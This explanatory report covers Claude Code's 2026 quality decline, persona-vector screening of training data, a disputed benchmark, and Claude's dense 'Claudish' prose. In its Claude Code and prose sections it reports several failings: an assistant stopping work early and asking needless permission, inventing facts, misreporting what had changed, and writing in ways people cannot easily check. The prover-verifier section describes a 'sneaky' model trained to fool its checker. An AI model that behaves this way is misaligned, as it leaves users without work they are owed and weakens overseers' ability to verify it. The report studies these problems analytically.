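Counting words can reveal a change only if someone already suspects a particular word. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which measure traits such as sycophancy inside the model. A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the vector for a trait, researchers prompt the model to show the trait in one set of replies and avoid it in another. They then average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The difference is the trait's vector. Researchers can strengthen the trait by adding the vector to the activations while the model writes, or weaken it by subtracting the vector.

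The main result that matters here is that the vectors can identify training data likely to give a model the trait, before anyone trains on it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate the measure. For a question x with a training reply y, the model first writes its own reply, y′. The score is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector and a stands for the activations. With only two numbers instead of thousands, v might be (0.6, 0.8), the activations for the training reply (3, 4) and those for the model's own reply (2, 1). The difference is (1, 3), and the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. A high score means that training on the reply would push the model towards the trait.

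Kowal and colleagues tested this by mixing harmless examples with harmful ones, such as bad medical advice, and removing the highest-scoring examples before training. The resulting models showed less of the harmful trait. The measure worked well when the harmful examples resembled the questions in the final test, but was less reliable when they didn't, as with a set of wrong solutions to maths problems. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for a standard method that estimates how each example would change the model's weights.

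Such a check probably could not have caught the goblins during reinforcement learning, because the model writes those replies as it trains and there is no finished dataset to inspect beforehand. It would have had a better chance with GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. A vector for playfulness might have picked out the examples with creatures in them, if they were as playful as the rest of Nerdy's output, but OpenAI would have had to think of measuring playfulness in data meant for ordinary replies. The result also depends on which model is used for the comparison. If that model already writes about goblins, its reply will be much like the training example, so the difference between them will be close to zero and the example will look harmless.

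Later research gives some reason to expect that a trait like playfulness corresponds to a measurable direction in a model's activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors form early, while a model is still learning to predict text, and that they still work after post-training. On this view, post-training mostly strengthens or weakens existing traits. The same seems to have happened with the goblins, though a favourite word is much narrower than a trait.

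*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found that training a model towards one trait also shifts others, in patterns that are real but hard to predict. Part of the shift came from the training itself, regardless of which trait was chosen. A developer who rewards nerdiness would therefore benefit from measuring several other traits afterwards, in conversations where the user hasn't asked for a nerdy personality.

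The blogger Bogdanovici complains that OpenAI did not say what else had spread in this way, and suggests sentence structures, kinds of humour and conversational rhythm as candidates. "Goblin" was easy to find because it is a rare and comical word. Overly chummy openings to replies would be much harder to count. OpenAI does not return in its account to the overfamiliarity that users had originally complained about.

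## The decline of Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's assistant for programmers. When asked to fix a bug, for example, it reads files, edits them, runs commands and checks the results, often for dozens of steps before it reports back. In March and April 2026, many of its heaviest users said it had become lazy, careless and forgetful. Some had kept logs of every step, which were much better evidence than the handful of old chats in which a blogger had found ChatGPT's early gremlins.

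On 23 April Anthropic published a postmortem that traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes affected Claude Code, the office assistant Cowork and the Agent SDK, a kit for building similar tools. The models' weights stayed the same, and developers who called the models directly through the API got the same quality as before.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected | Purpose | Explanation |
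|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits | Intended change |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Quicker, cheaper return to idle sessions | Fault |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Less wordy replies | Side effect |

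The lower effort and the deleted reasoning overlapped for twelve days. The word limits came later, and from 10 to 16 April none of the three changes applied to people who had installed the latest version. Complaints continued through that week, perhaps because people were describing problems from a few days earlier.

### The lower default effort

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set Claude Code's default reasoning effort to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and that it used many tokens. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks but much shorter waits. The company made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in a dialog inside the product.

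*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's site, explains that besides waiting time, effort influences how many files Claude reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. At a lower setting, Claude might edit a program after reading two files instead of six, then stop to ask whether it should go on. A programmer who had missed the dialog would probably call that laziness.

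Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium effort. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Pro subscribers could not change the effort level in Cowork or the desktop app. On 7 April, Anthropic returned the default to high, and it later gave Opus 4.7 a default one level higher.

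Anthropic made this change expecting it to give most people slightly worse answers, which it accepted for the sake of speed. It now calls this "the wrong tradeoff". Its statement in the same postmortem that "we never intentionally degrade our models" is therefore true only in the narrow sense that the model itself did not change.

### Reasoning that vanished after a break

Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new request, along with the rest of the conversation, so Claude can take account of why it made an edit an hour ago. Reprocessing a long conversation for every request would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic caches the processed form for a while and reuses it. After a long pause the cache is empty, and the next message requires processing the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports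 an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. Someone who returned after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens could use a significant part of their usage allowance on a single message.

On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to reduce the processing needed when a user returned to a Claude Code session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once and then keep new reasoning as usual. Because of a bug, it repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block of reasoning.

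Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch to an idle session and reports that an online shop sometimes ships an order twice. Claude works out that the payment company occasionally sends the same confirmation twice. It adds three lines of code that skip any confirmation already on file, but explains them only in its hidden reasoning. The programmer asks for a new label on a button, and Claude changes it. Then the programmer asks Claude to tidy up the payment code.

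If the software had worked as designed, the reasoning about double confirmations would still have been in the conversation. With the bug, the model received only the newest block, about the button. It could see that it had added three lines, but not why. Because a confirmation should never arrive twice, the lines looked redundant, so Claude deleted them and the shop went back to shipping some orders twice.

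The bug deleted only Claude's reasoning. If Claude had explained the three lines in its reply or in a code comment, the explanation would have survived, so the bug could affect two users quite differently. It was worst for those who sent a follow-up message while Claude was using a tool, because Claude Code treated the message as a new turn and deleted the reasoning for the current task as well.

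The deletions also made sessions use more tokens, although the change was intended to save them. Anthropic can reuse its cache only while the earlier part of the conversation stays the same, and the bug kept altering that part. The company believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast.

Anthropic described the bug as a corner case because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, but some people used such sessions routinely. The day after the postmortem, Willison had eleven of them open, having already closed dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions. Someone who started a new session for every task would never have encountered the bug. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

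Even the intended version would have removed some of Claude's memory. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic wanted to save money on idle sessions and that "latency" was an excuse. Anthropic cited speed in the summary of its account and the cost to users in the detailed explanation. It may have been sincere about either reason, and the change would have saved it computing power in both cases.

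### The word limits

Opus 4.7, whose prose later drew complaints of its own, tended to write at length. Before its release on 16 April, Anthropic tried to restrain it through training, through the way Claude Code displayed its thinking and through the system prompt. One new line told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and its final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. (A tool call is a request to run a command, open a file or the like.)

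Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic ran ablations on the system prompt with a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line from the prompt on 20 April.

Anthropic did not name the evaluation or say how often it repeated the test, and "3%" could mean three percentage points or 3 percent of the previous score. If a team runs enough evaluations, one of them will probably show a drop by chance. But a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, and withdrawing one sentence had little downside for Anthropic.

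Anthropic also did not explain why shorter remarks led to worse code. A plausible reason is that the model builds on what it has already written. In twenty-five words, it can say that a test fails because of a time zone and that the date parser needs changing, but it can hardly compare two possible causes and note which files to check to decide between them. Anthropic says in the postmortem that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems.

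A style instruction that set word limits had the side effect of reducing coding quality. Anthropic wrote it for Opus 4.7 but also applied it to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so users who stayed with Opus 4.6 that week got different instructions under the same model name. Those who switched to Opus 4.7 on its first day got the new model and the word limits together, and couldn't easily tell which had caused a given change.

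InfoQ cites a Reddit user who reported that brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn them. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not in the withdrawn line and may belong to other instructions that Anthropic never promised to remove. The success of this user's workaround is weak evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis, though InfoQ treats it as confirmation. The workaround targeted five supposed problems at once, and only its author judged the results.

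### Stella Laurenzo's logs

On 2 April, three weeks before the postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained publicly on GitHub that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. Her complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Her evidence came from 6,852 session logs containing 234,760 tool calls, recorded between January and March during work on a compiler.

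Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), which credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, gives the main results. Claude went from reading 6.6 files per edit to 2.0, a drop of 70 percent. A script that checked for unacceptable reasons to stop working recorded 173 violations in 17 days, after recording none before. API requests rose 80-fold for roughly the same human effort. Claude also used the word "simplest" more than seven times as often, which is consistent with looking for shortcuts but is weak evidence by itself.

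Laurenzo linked all this to shallower thinking, which was harder to show because 10,725 of the 17,871 reasoning blocks in the logs had no readable text. The analysis estimated their length from each block's signature, a string of characters used to check that the reasoning is genuine. In the 7,146 blocks with readable text, signature length and reasoning length had a correlation of 0.971. The estimates for the other blocks assume that this relationship still held once the text was hidden.

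Cherny replied that Laurenzo was probably misreading at least part of the data. He said Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning but had not reduced it. He also pointed out two real changes. Since early February, Opus 4.6 had used "adaptive thinking", in which the model determines how much to reason about each task, and in early March the default effort had dropped to medium.

Hidden text could not explain the drop in file reads, because the logs recorded every file Claude opened. Fewer reads, early stopping and needless requests for permission are also roughly what one would expect at a lower effort setting. But the logs covered only one project. A team may need Claude to read more files while exploring a problem in January than while finishing it in March, and running several assistants at once would multiply the API requests. The script's count of zero is informative only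 if the script was already running before the trouble began.

A more serious problem for Anthropic's account is that the decline reportedly began before any of the three causes. Agent Hypervisor puts its start in mid-February, and Laurenzo blamed the February updates in the title of the complaint. Anthropic did not lower the default effort until 4 March. The caching bug could have affected only the last six days of March, and the word limits came after Laurenzo had filed the complaint. InfoQ finds that the reported symptoms "align closely" with the three causes, which is fair as a description of the symptoms but not of their timing.

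Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. Cherny, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, described five transcripts that a user had submitted. Every request had been sent at high effort, so the default effort setting had not caused the errors. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented things, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and offered a setting that disabled adaptive thinking.

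Five transcripts are a small sample, and the workaround had mixed results. One user reported a huge improvement, but another posted several new failures after trying it. Anthropic's postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking. If Cherny's suspicion was right, some of the decline came from how Opus 4.6 had worked since its release, and the April repairs did not address that part.

Other complaints also suggest a cause besides the default setting. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft whom Nolan quotes, had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude sloppy and prone to repeat its mistakes. Repetition was a symptom of the caching bug, which was active around that time, but a lack of reasoning on some turns could also have caused it.

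### The BridgeMind benchmark

Around 12 April the company BridgeMind reported that Opus 4.6's accuracy on the hallucination test in its benchmark, BridgeBench, had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent, moving the model from second place to tenth. This looked like independent proof of a decline. BridgeMind said that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model, the users' word for weakening it secretly.

The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first run used six tasks and the second used 30, according to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*. On the six tasks common to both, Opus 4.6 scored 85.4 percent in the second run. It had scored between 87 and 88 percent in the first, according to another article, copied on MEXC, which also quotes Calcraft's verdict of "incredibly bad science".

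The new tasks can account for nearly all of the fall. If all 30 tasks counted equally and six of them averaged 85.4 percent, the other 24 must have averaged about 64 percent for the overall average to be 68.3 percent. Those 24 tasks were harder for Opus 4.6. The drop to tenth place would also mean little if BridgeMind had not tested the rival models on the same 24 tasks.

Some of the other figures are inconsistent. If the original run had only six tasks, its score on those six should be the published 83.3 percent, but Calcraft's comparison puts it at 87 or more, so the two may have used different measures. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports BridgeMind's claim that hallucinations had risen 98 percent, but a drop in accuracy from 83.3 to 68.3 percent raises the error rate from 16.7 to 31.7 percent, an increase of 90 percent.

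A difference of two or three points on six tasks could easily be chance. One commenter in the Hacker News thread by bratao (2026), *Claude Opus 4.6 accuracy on BridgeBench hallucination test drops*, assumed that BridgeMind had run the test only once because it didn't report the number of runs. Another was unconvinced and wondered how anyone could miss how much worse Claude Code had become since the winter.

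Both commenters could have been right. A benchmark that calls the model through the API, as most do, would not have detected any of Anthropic's three changes, because they affected only the software around the model. And if BridgeMind ran its second test shortly before announcing it, Anthropic had already restored the default effort and fixed the caching bug by then. The benchmark therefore isn't evidence for or against the complaints about Claude Code.

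### Why Anthropic's checks missed the problems

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the new complaints from the usual ones. Because each change affected different people at different times, the reports looked like a vague general decline, as they had during the serving faults of 2025.

Anthropic's own staff were less likely to notice the decline because many of them used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, rather than the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments also made the caching bug harder to reproduce. One, on message queuing, ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

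The faulty code had also passed several human and automated reviews and every automated test. To catch the bug, a test would have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour, continue it for several turns and then check what information Claude still had about its earlier decisions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, with access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

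Anthropic's evaluations did detect the effect of lower effort, although InfoQ writes that they caught none of the three issues. The company knew that medium effort was slightly worse but misjudged how much users would mind. An average over many tasks can easily understate such a loss, because effort makes no difference to tasks the model can already do. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026), a mid-tier model looked for eight planted faults in a program and solved ten maths and counting problems, three times each at low, medium and high effort. The model got full marks in all 18 runs, but high effort took about half as long again on the code and a third longer on the problems.

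Latitude's *Reasoning effort only matters without tests* describes an AI agent fixing a small bug that had a tempting but wrong solution. When the agent could run the tests, it succeeded every time at all five effort levels. When it couldn't, its success rate started at zero and rose with effort. This was a single bug, chosen because it was the only task in the set on which models had ever performed differently. Still, the result suggests how a company could see a small loss on average while someone working on a compiler, where mistakes may not show up for days, sees a large one.

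The word limits passed testing because the original set of evaluations was too narrow, and a 3 percent drop is hard to detect in any case. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), published two months earlier, reported that changing only the computing resources given to a programming test could shift scores by more than the few points that often separate the leading models. An engineer who saw a 3 percent drop in one run could reasonably have blamed the test machines.

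The breakthrough came from users who sent in their sessions with Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. From the five transcripts, Cherny could check the effort setting on every request and see which turns had no reasoning. The ablations and the wider evaluations then exposed the word limits.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changed the system prompt. It also promised to release changes that might make Claude less capable gradually, after a waiting period. It reset all subscribers' usage limits. Later in 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic had cut the Claude Code prompt by 80 percent, and that long lists of prohibitions can make the newest models' work worse. Anthropic still tested new features on its employees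 first and kept the ones they continued to use. This is a sensible way to find useful features, but it would not have revealed a bug that employees couldn't see in their own version of the software.

### What Anthropic told its users

Many subscribers were angrier about Anthropic's answers than about the changes. Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" and that several had cancelled. On 16 April, Axios asked the company about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), and Anthropic pointed to a 6 March post by Cherny explaining how to change the effort setting. By the time Axios asked, Anthropic had restored the old default, and on 10 April it had fixed a bug that changing the effort setting could not have resolved. Rajesh Jethwa, a software executive quoted by LeadDev, called the postmortem constructive but noted that it came about seven weeks after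 the first change.

As in 2025, many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, this time perhaps for Mythos, a larger model it had not yet released to the public. The company denied any connection but, as InfoQ reports, admitted to Fortune that computing power was scarce throughout the industry. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links changes of this kind to the shortage. Lower effort saves computing power whatever the reason for it. But Anthropic restored high effort within five weeks and set Opus 4.7 even higher, which would be odd if the shortage had forced it to lower effort.

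Axios also mentions habituation, the possibility that people had grown used to a tool that once seemed magical and now noticed its flaws. The postmortem shows that habituation can't explain all the complaints, but it may explain some, particularly from people who used neither medium effort nor old sessions. Asking Claude what had changed did not help. It told the analyst Patrick Moorhead that Anthropic had reduced thinking "across all surfaces including claude.ai", but the postmortem limits the changes to Claude Code, Cowork and the Agent SDK.

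Some users may also have received responses from another model without knowing it. Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. Reddit users complained that it did this more often than they expected and recorded it only in detailed logs. The postmortem does not address this, and the complaints do not establish that Claude Code had begun using Haiku more often.

### The claim about effort levels in August

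Anthropic runs A/B tests on its users, as OpenAI did before launching the flattering GPT-4o. In April it briefly tested a Pro plan without Claude Code on about 2 percent of new subscribers. In August a claim circulated about a less visible test. BriefTea wrote in *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (2026) that Anthropic was "reportedly" running an experiment in which the high setting performed like the previous low one for some users. It said the experiment affected only Claude Code from version 2.1.236 onwards and did not include the model Opus 5.

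A test like that would be very confusing for the users in it. Two programmers could have the same version, model and setting on their screens, and one of them would get an assistant that read fewer files and gave up sooner. That person would naturally conclude that the model had got worse, and the other would disagree. They could not settle the argument by checking their settings, because a label such as "high" does not stand for a fixed amount of work, and Anthropic decides what each level means for each model.

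BriefTea's report is sixty words long and contains no measurements and no response from Anthropic. It is evidence that people were making the claim, but not that the experiment took place. Such an experiment would be an intended change, even if the users in it thought it was a fault.

Users could have tested the claim by running the same task several times on an older and a newer version of Claude Code and comparing how many tokens each version used. The task would have to be difficult, because the low and high settings can use almost the same number of tokens on an easy one, such as Willison's pelican.

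## Claude's dense technical prose in 2026

By the summer of 2026 many regular users of Claude were complaining that they could no longer follow what it wrote. Its replies were grammatical and usually correct, but full of jargon, odd metaphors and references to things the reader had never heard of. People called the style "Claudish".

In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes Claude's prose as very concise statements about fairly complicated relationships, with expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". Most of these terms come from technical fields. Builders call a wall load-bearing if the house would collapse without it, and programmers say a feature is gated on a setting if it runs only when the setting is on. But Claude uses such terms unusually often and takes them from many fields, so few readers know them all. Deng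 built a translator from "Claudish" into ordinary English, which drew over a million views on X.

The first two examples below, both written by AI models, come from *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026). The third is invented. The plain versions involve some guessing because the originals are unclear.

| Claudish | Plain English |
|---|---|
| "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | I ran each new test on the old code and confirmed that it failed. |
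| "is_file() swallows that and returns False" | When that error occurs, is_file() ignores it and reports that there is no such file. |
| The retry guard is load-bearing, so cleanup is now gated on it. | The program needs the check that stops it from charging a card twice, so I kept it. The cleanup now runs only if that check has passed. |

The first sentence, from Opus 5, relies on jargon. Programmers' tools show failed tests in red, and a new test for a bug ought to fail on the faulty code. The second uses "swallow" figuratively for a function, which is common among programmers but obscure to anyone else. The third requires the reader to know what "the retry guard" is, a name Claude might have made up while working and never mentioned to the user.

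People also use "Claudish" for a less technical habit. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) complains of "short punchy sentences" and quotes "Menu layout? Nearly the same." from a web article that sounds like Claude. This style may be irritating, but it is easy to understand. The two habits may have different causes, and a test for one can easily miss the other.

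### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5

Anthropic described the dense style before most people had encountered it. In April 2026, it published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview without releasing the model to the public. The card included an experimental chapter of staff impressions. According to *Section 7*, a summary of that chapter, Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack discussions about itself and asked it to describe its habits. The model wrote that it defaulted to compressed technical prose that assumed the reader shared its context. Compared with earlier models, it seemed to have a richer model of its own mind and "a thinner model of yours". It listed "genuinely", "wedge" and "belt and suspenders" among its favourite expressions.

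Anthropic presented these observations as illustrations rather than evidence. A model's description of itself is not very reliable, but this one drew on comments from people who worked with the model every day, some of whom had probably already noticed how dense its prose was.

Opus 4.7 followed later in April, Fable 5 in June, and then Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Every, a publication whose staff test new models for writing and programming, found the original Fable powerful but hard to understand. One of its writers, Katie Parrott, felt "burned by two Claude models in a row".

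Opus 5 could be both dense and wordy. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Opus 5's replies can run long and that a lower effort setting doesn't reliably shorten them. It also says that Claude's latest models may skip the summary after using a tool and go straight to the next action. This saves time, but a user who returns to a task after twenty minutes may find only a remark about the latest step, with no explanation of the earlier ones.

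Fable 5.1 came out around the beginning of September. Anthropic claimed to have improved its writing, promising less stock phrasing, shorter updates and closer attention to instructions about writing. The publication Every tested the model for about a week before launch; Anthropic provided access but had no input on the review. The first message from Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, was "I can actually understand what it's saying." In Every's writing tests, Fable 5.1 wrote at a seventh-grade reading level, one grade below Fable 5 and two below GPT-5.6 Sol.

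The testers' remarks are better evidence of clarity than the grade levels. Every doesn't name its formula, but a common one, Flesch–Kincaid, uses only the average length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives "The guard gates the run" a grade of −1.8, below first-grade level, because it has only five words of one syllable each. Its plain translation, "The program starts only if the check has passed," gets 2.3, so the formula rates the cryptic sentence as four grades easier. Formulas of this kind measure only the length of sentences and words, so they cannot detect undefined terms.

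Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and its prompting guide now lists "writing density" among the differences between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### Kernion's explanation

The day after Opus 5.5 came out, Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, explained why Opus 4.6 had been the company's last model to write really well. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) summarised his explanation in *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026). After Opus 4.6, Anthropic put more effort into mathematics and code. It also trained its models extensively to write technical explanations for other AI models, which Kernion considers the main source of Claudish.

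A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. One model finds a bug and explains it, a second model repairs the program using the explanation, and both earn a reward if the repair works. The first model could write 120 words that define every term. Or it could write 40 words full of labels from the thirty pages of code and notes that both models have, and use the saved space for two more facts about the bug. The second model can immediately match every label to its source, so the extra facts make a successful repair more likely and the shorter explanation scores higher. A person reading it would have to search the thirty pages for each label.

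Kernion similarly argues that language models have a far larger working memory than people and notice subtler cues, so writing that suits them is too dense for us. Some training rewards encourage text that helps models, while others encourage text that people find easy to read. The more a company trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward simple, readable explanations to compensate. Kernion thought Opus 5.5 balanced the two better and was happier with its writing than with any other model's since Opus 4.6, but did not claim that it wrote better than Opus 4.6.

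Kernion was in a position to know what the training involved, and the account is unflattering to Anthropic. But it included no figures or experiments. Anthropic has not published how much of this training each model received, or compared two models that differed only in that respect. Many other things changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.

One observation in the Mythos Preview chapter fits the explanation poorly. When Mythos Preview delegated parts of a task to subagents, which are other AI models working under its direction, Anthropic's staff saw it give them curt commands that explained trivial things at length and left out context they needed. A model trained extensively to write for other models should have done this well. Perhaps it had learned to be dense without learning what its reader needed to know, though the staff's observation is only an impression.

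If Kernion is right, Claudish was a side effect of Anthropic wanting models that could explain technical work to each other. The style also appeared in replies to people, much as mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

### Training for correct answers

In the 2024 paper *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, people with limited time found the model's written solutions harder to check.

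They then trained a second, smaller model to judge whether a solution was correct, and rewarded the first model for correct solutions that the smaller one accepted. They also trained a "sneaky" version of the first model to write wrong solutions that fooled the smaller model, so that the smaller model learned to look for errors. As training went on, people became better at checking the honest solutions, although no person had rated them for clarity.

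This result qualifies Kernion's explanation. Text written for a model can still be readable to people, because a small model may need the same intermediate steps as a person in a hurry. A very capable model that can see the entire project can do without those steps. Developers could therefore use weaker models as readers during training, although what helps people check school mathematics may not help them follow a report on a large program.

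In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a more extreme case, a model called R1-Zero that it trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. The model became much better at mathematics and code, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek later added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered the model's scores.

Clark and colleagues tested whether pressure to save words is enough to change a model's grammar. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn lists of facts about an event into English sentences. Each event allowed two correct wordings, usually one shorter than the other, such as "I am sure that she left" and "I am sure she left". They penalised length in the reward but did not instruct the model to be concise or drop optional words.

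People sometimes include "that" and sometimes omit it, depending on context, and they are more likely to include it when the words after it are hard to predict. Without any restraint on how far it could move from its earlier behaviour, the trained model omitted "that" in over 98 percent of cases, even with the smallest length penalty. With such a restraint, its preference for omitting "that" rose more gradually as the penalty increased.

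The formula e^(d/β), which showed how training can amplify sycophancy, also explains this pattern. Clark and colleagues set β, the strength of the restraint, at 0.04. Suppose the model starts by leaving out "that" half the time. If leaving it out earns 0.04 more reward than including it, the rate of omission rises to about 73 percent, or to 88 percent if the advantage is 0.08. As β approaches zero, the rate approaches 100 percent however small the advantage.

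The model also dropped "that" in constructions it had not seen in training, such as "so that". But the habit spread to only one of four unrelated choices, the one between phrases like "the roof of the house" and "the house's roof", and only without the restraint. The experiment shows how a length penalty could make a model omit small words, but it doesn't explain where "load-bearing" came from or why a model would describe functions as swallowing things.

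A simple length penalty should make a model's replies short, but a model that writes for AI readers could still write long replies that leave out what those readers already know. Opus 5's long replies fit the second explanation better, unless Anthropic penalised length in only some kinds of training.

### Hard-to-read grammar in nine recent models

If the cause is training on mathematics and code, other companies' models should have similar problems. Clark and colleagues also looked for these problems in nine recent models: four versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. They added five small open models for comparison. The models had conversations of up to 12 turns on ten topics, and the nine recent ones also looked for bugs in five public programs. All 14 wrote essays on seven school assignments, and the researchers compared the resulting 980 essays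 with 2,934 good student essays.

The researchers counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading. One was nouns used as verbs, as when Fable 5 wrote "calendar it" for putting something in a calendar. Another was strings of three or more nouns, such as Sonnet 5's "horror movie soundtrack generator", where the reader has to work out which nouns belong together. They also measured how far apart related words were, how often a model used unusual word combinations, and how often it made a thing the subject of a verb that normally needs a person or an animal.

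All nine recent models used more unusual word combinations than people did, and more often paired objects with verbs meant for living things. In conversation, most of them also used more stacked nouns, put related words further apart, and more often left out "that" or "which" in phrases like "the house the contractors built".

The human texts were not an ideal match. The researchers used film and television subtitles for conversation, and these seldom include practical explanations, such as how to fix a budget. So they also machine-translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English, then compared the result with the original. If stacked nouns became rarer, the model had probably chosen them when a more ordinary wording was available. Most of the features did become rarer, particularly in conversations and coding sessions. However, machine translation can also lose the meaning.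 It might turn "verified red" into an ordinary phrase that means something else, which would look like a simpler way of saying the same thing.

The small Llama models' writing changed least in translation, so the method doesn't rate all text as difficult. The best evidence on the role of training comes from the three versions of Olmo, another open model. The effects were smallest in the base version, which had only learned to predict text, larger in the version trained to follow instructions, and largest in the one trained to reason. The reasoning version's writing was about as far from ordinary English as that of the recent commercial models. Kernion's explanation would predict this, but reasoning models often also learn from other models' worked solutions, so Olmo might have picked up part of the style by imitation.

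Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. These grammatical differences support Anthropic's claim of improvement.

Clark and colleagues inferred the texts' difficulty from features that had slowed readers in other experiments, without asking anyone to read the texts themselves. They covered ten topics and five programs, so one or two unusual conversations could affect the results. A direct test of Kernion's explanation would ask people and AI models questions about the same passages by Opus 5, using both the dense version and a plain one. If models answered nearly as well from the dense version as from the plain one, while people did much worse from the dense version, that would be strong evidence that Claude had learned to write for models.

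### Imitation, leftover reasoning and cheaper serving

Some users suspected that the newer models had learned their style from Mythos, either by imitating its text or because it graded their replies during training. If so, they should share its particular expressions as well as its density, and there is a little evidence that they do. "Genuinely" was on Mythos Preview's list of habits in April, and *AI Tells* (2026), a study by the digital marketing agency Graphite, found that Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 did. But Mythos Preview may have picked up the word from an older Claude model, and Anthropic has not said whether Mythos helped to train its successors. Comparing how often the words on Mythos Preview's list appear in text from Opus 4.6, which came out before it, and from Opus 4.7 would help to settle this.

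A style can spread through imitation. cmart finds the same voice in Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and attributes it to training on Claude's output, but gives no counts. A loop like the one that preserved ChatGPT's goblins could also pass favourite phrases from one Claude model to the next. But imitation doesn't explain how Mythos acquired the style. If Mythos graded the other models' replies, the imitation explanation is nearly the same as Kernion's, because those models would have learned to write for an AI reader, Mythos.

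Another suspicion was that the style of Claude's private working notes was carrying over into its replies. A model that reasons before it answers can abbreviate freely in its notes, because only the model has to use them. If so, replies should get denser after long reasoning or many tool calls, and some programmers did find Claude harder to follow the longer it worked. Clark and colleagues also found weaker effects in essays written from a single prompt than in long conversations and coding sessions. But the essays also differed in subject and form, so session length may not have been the reason.

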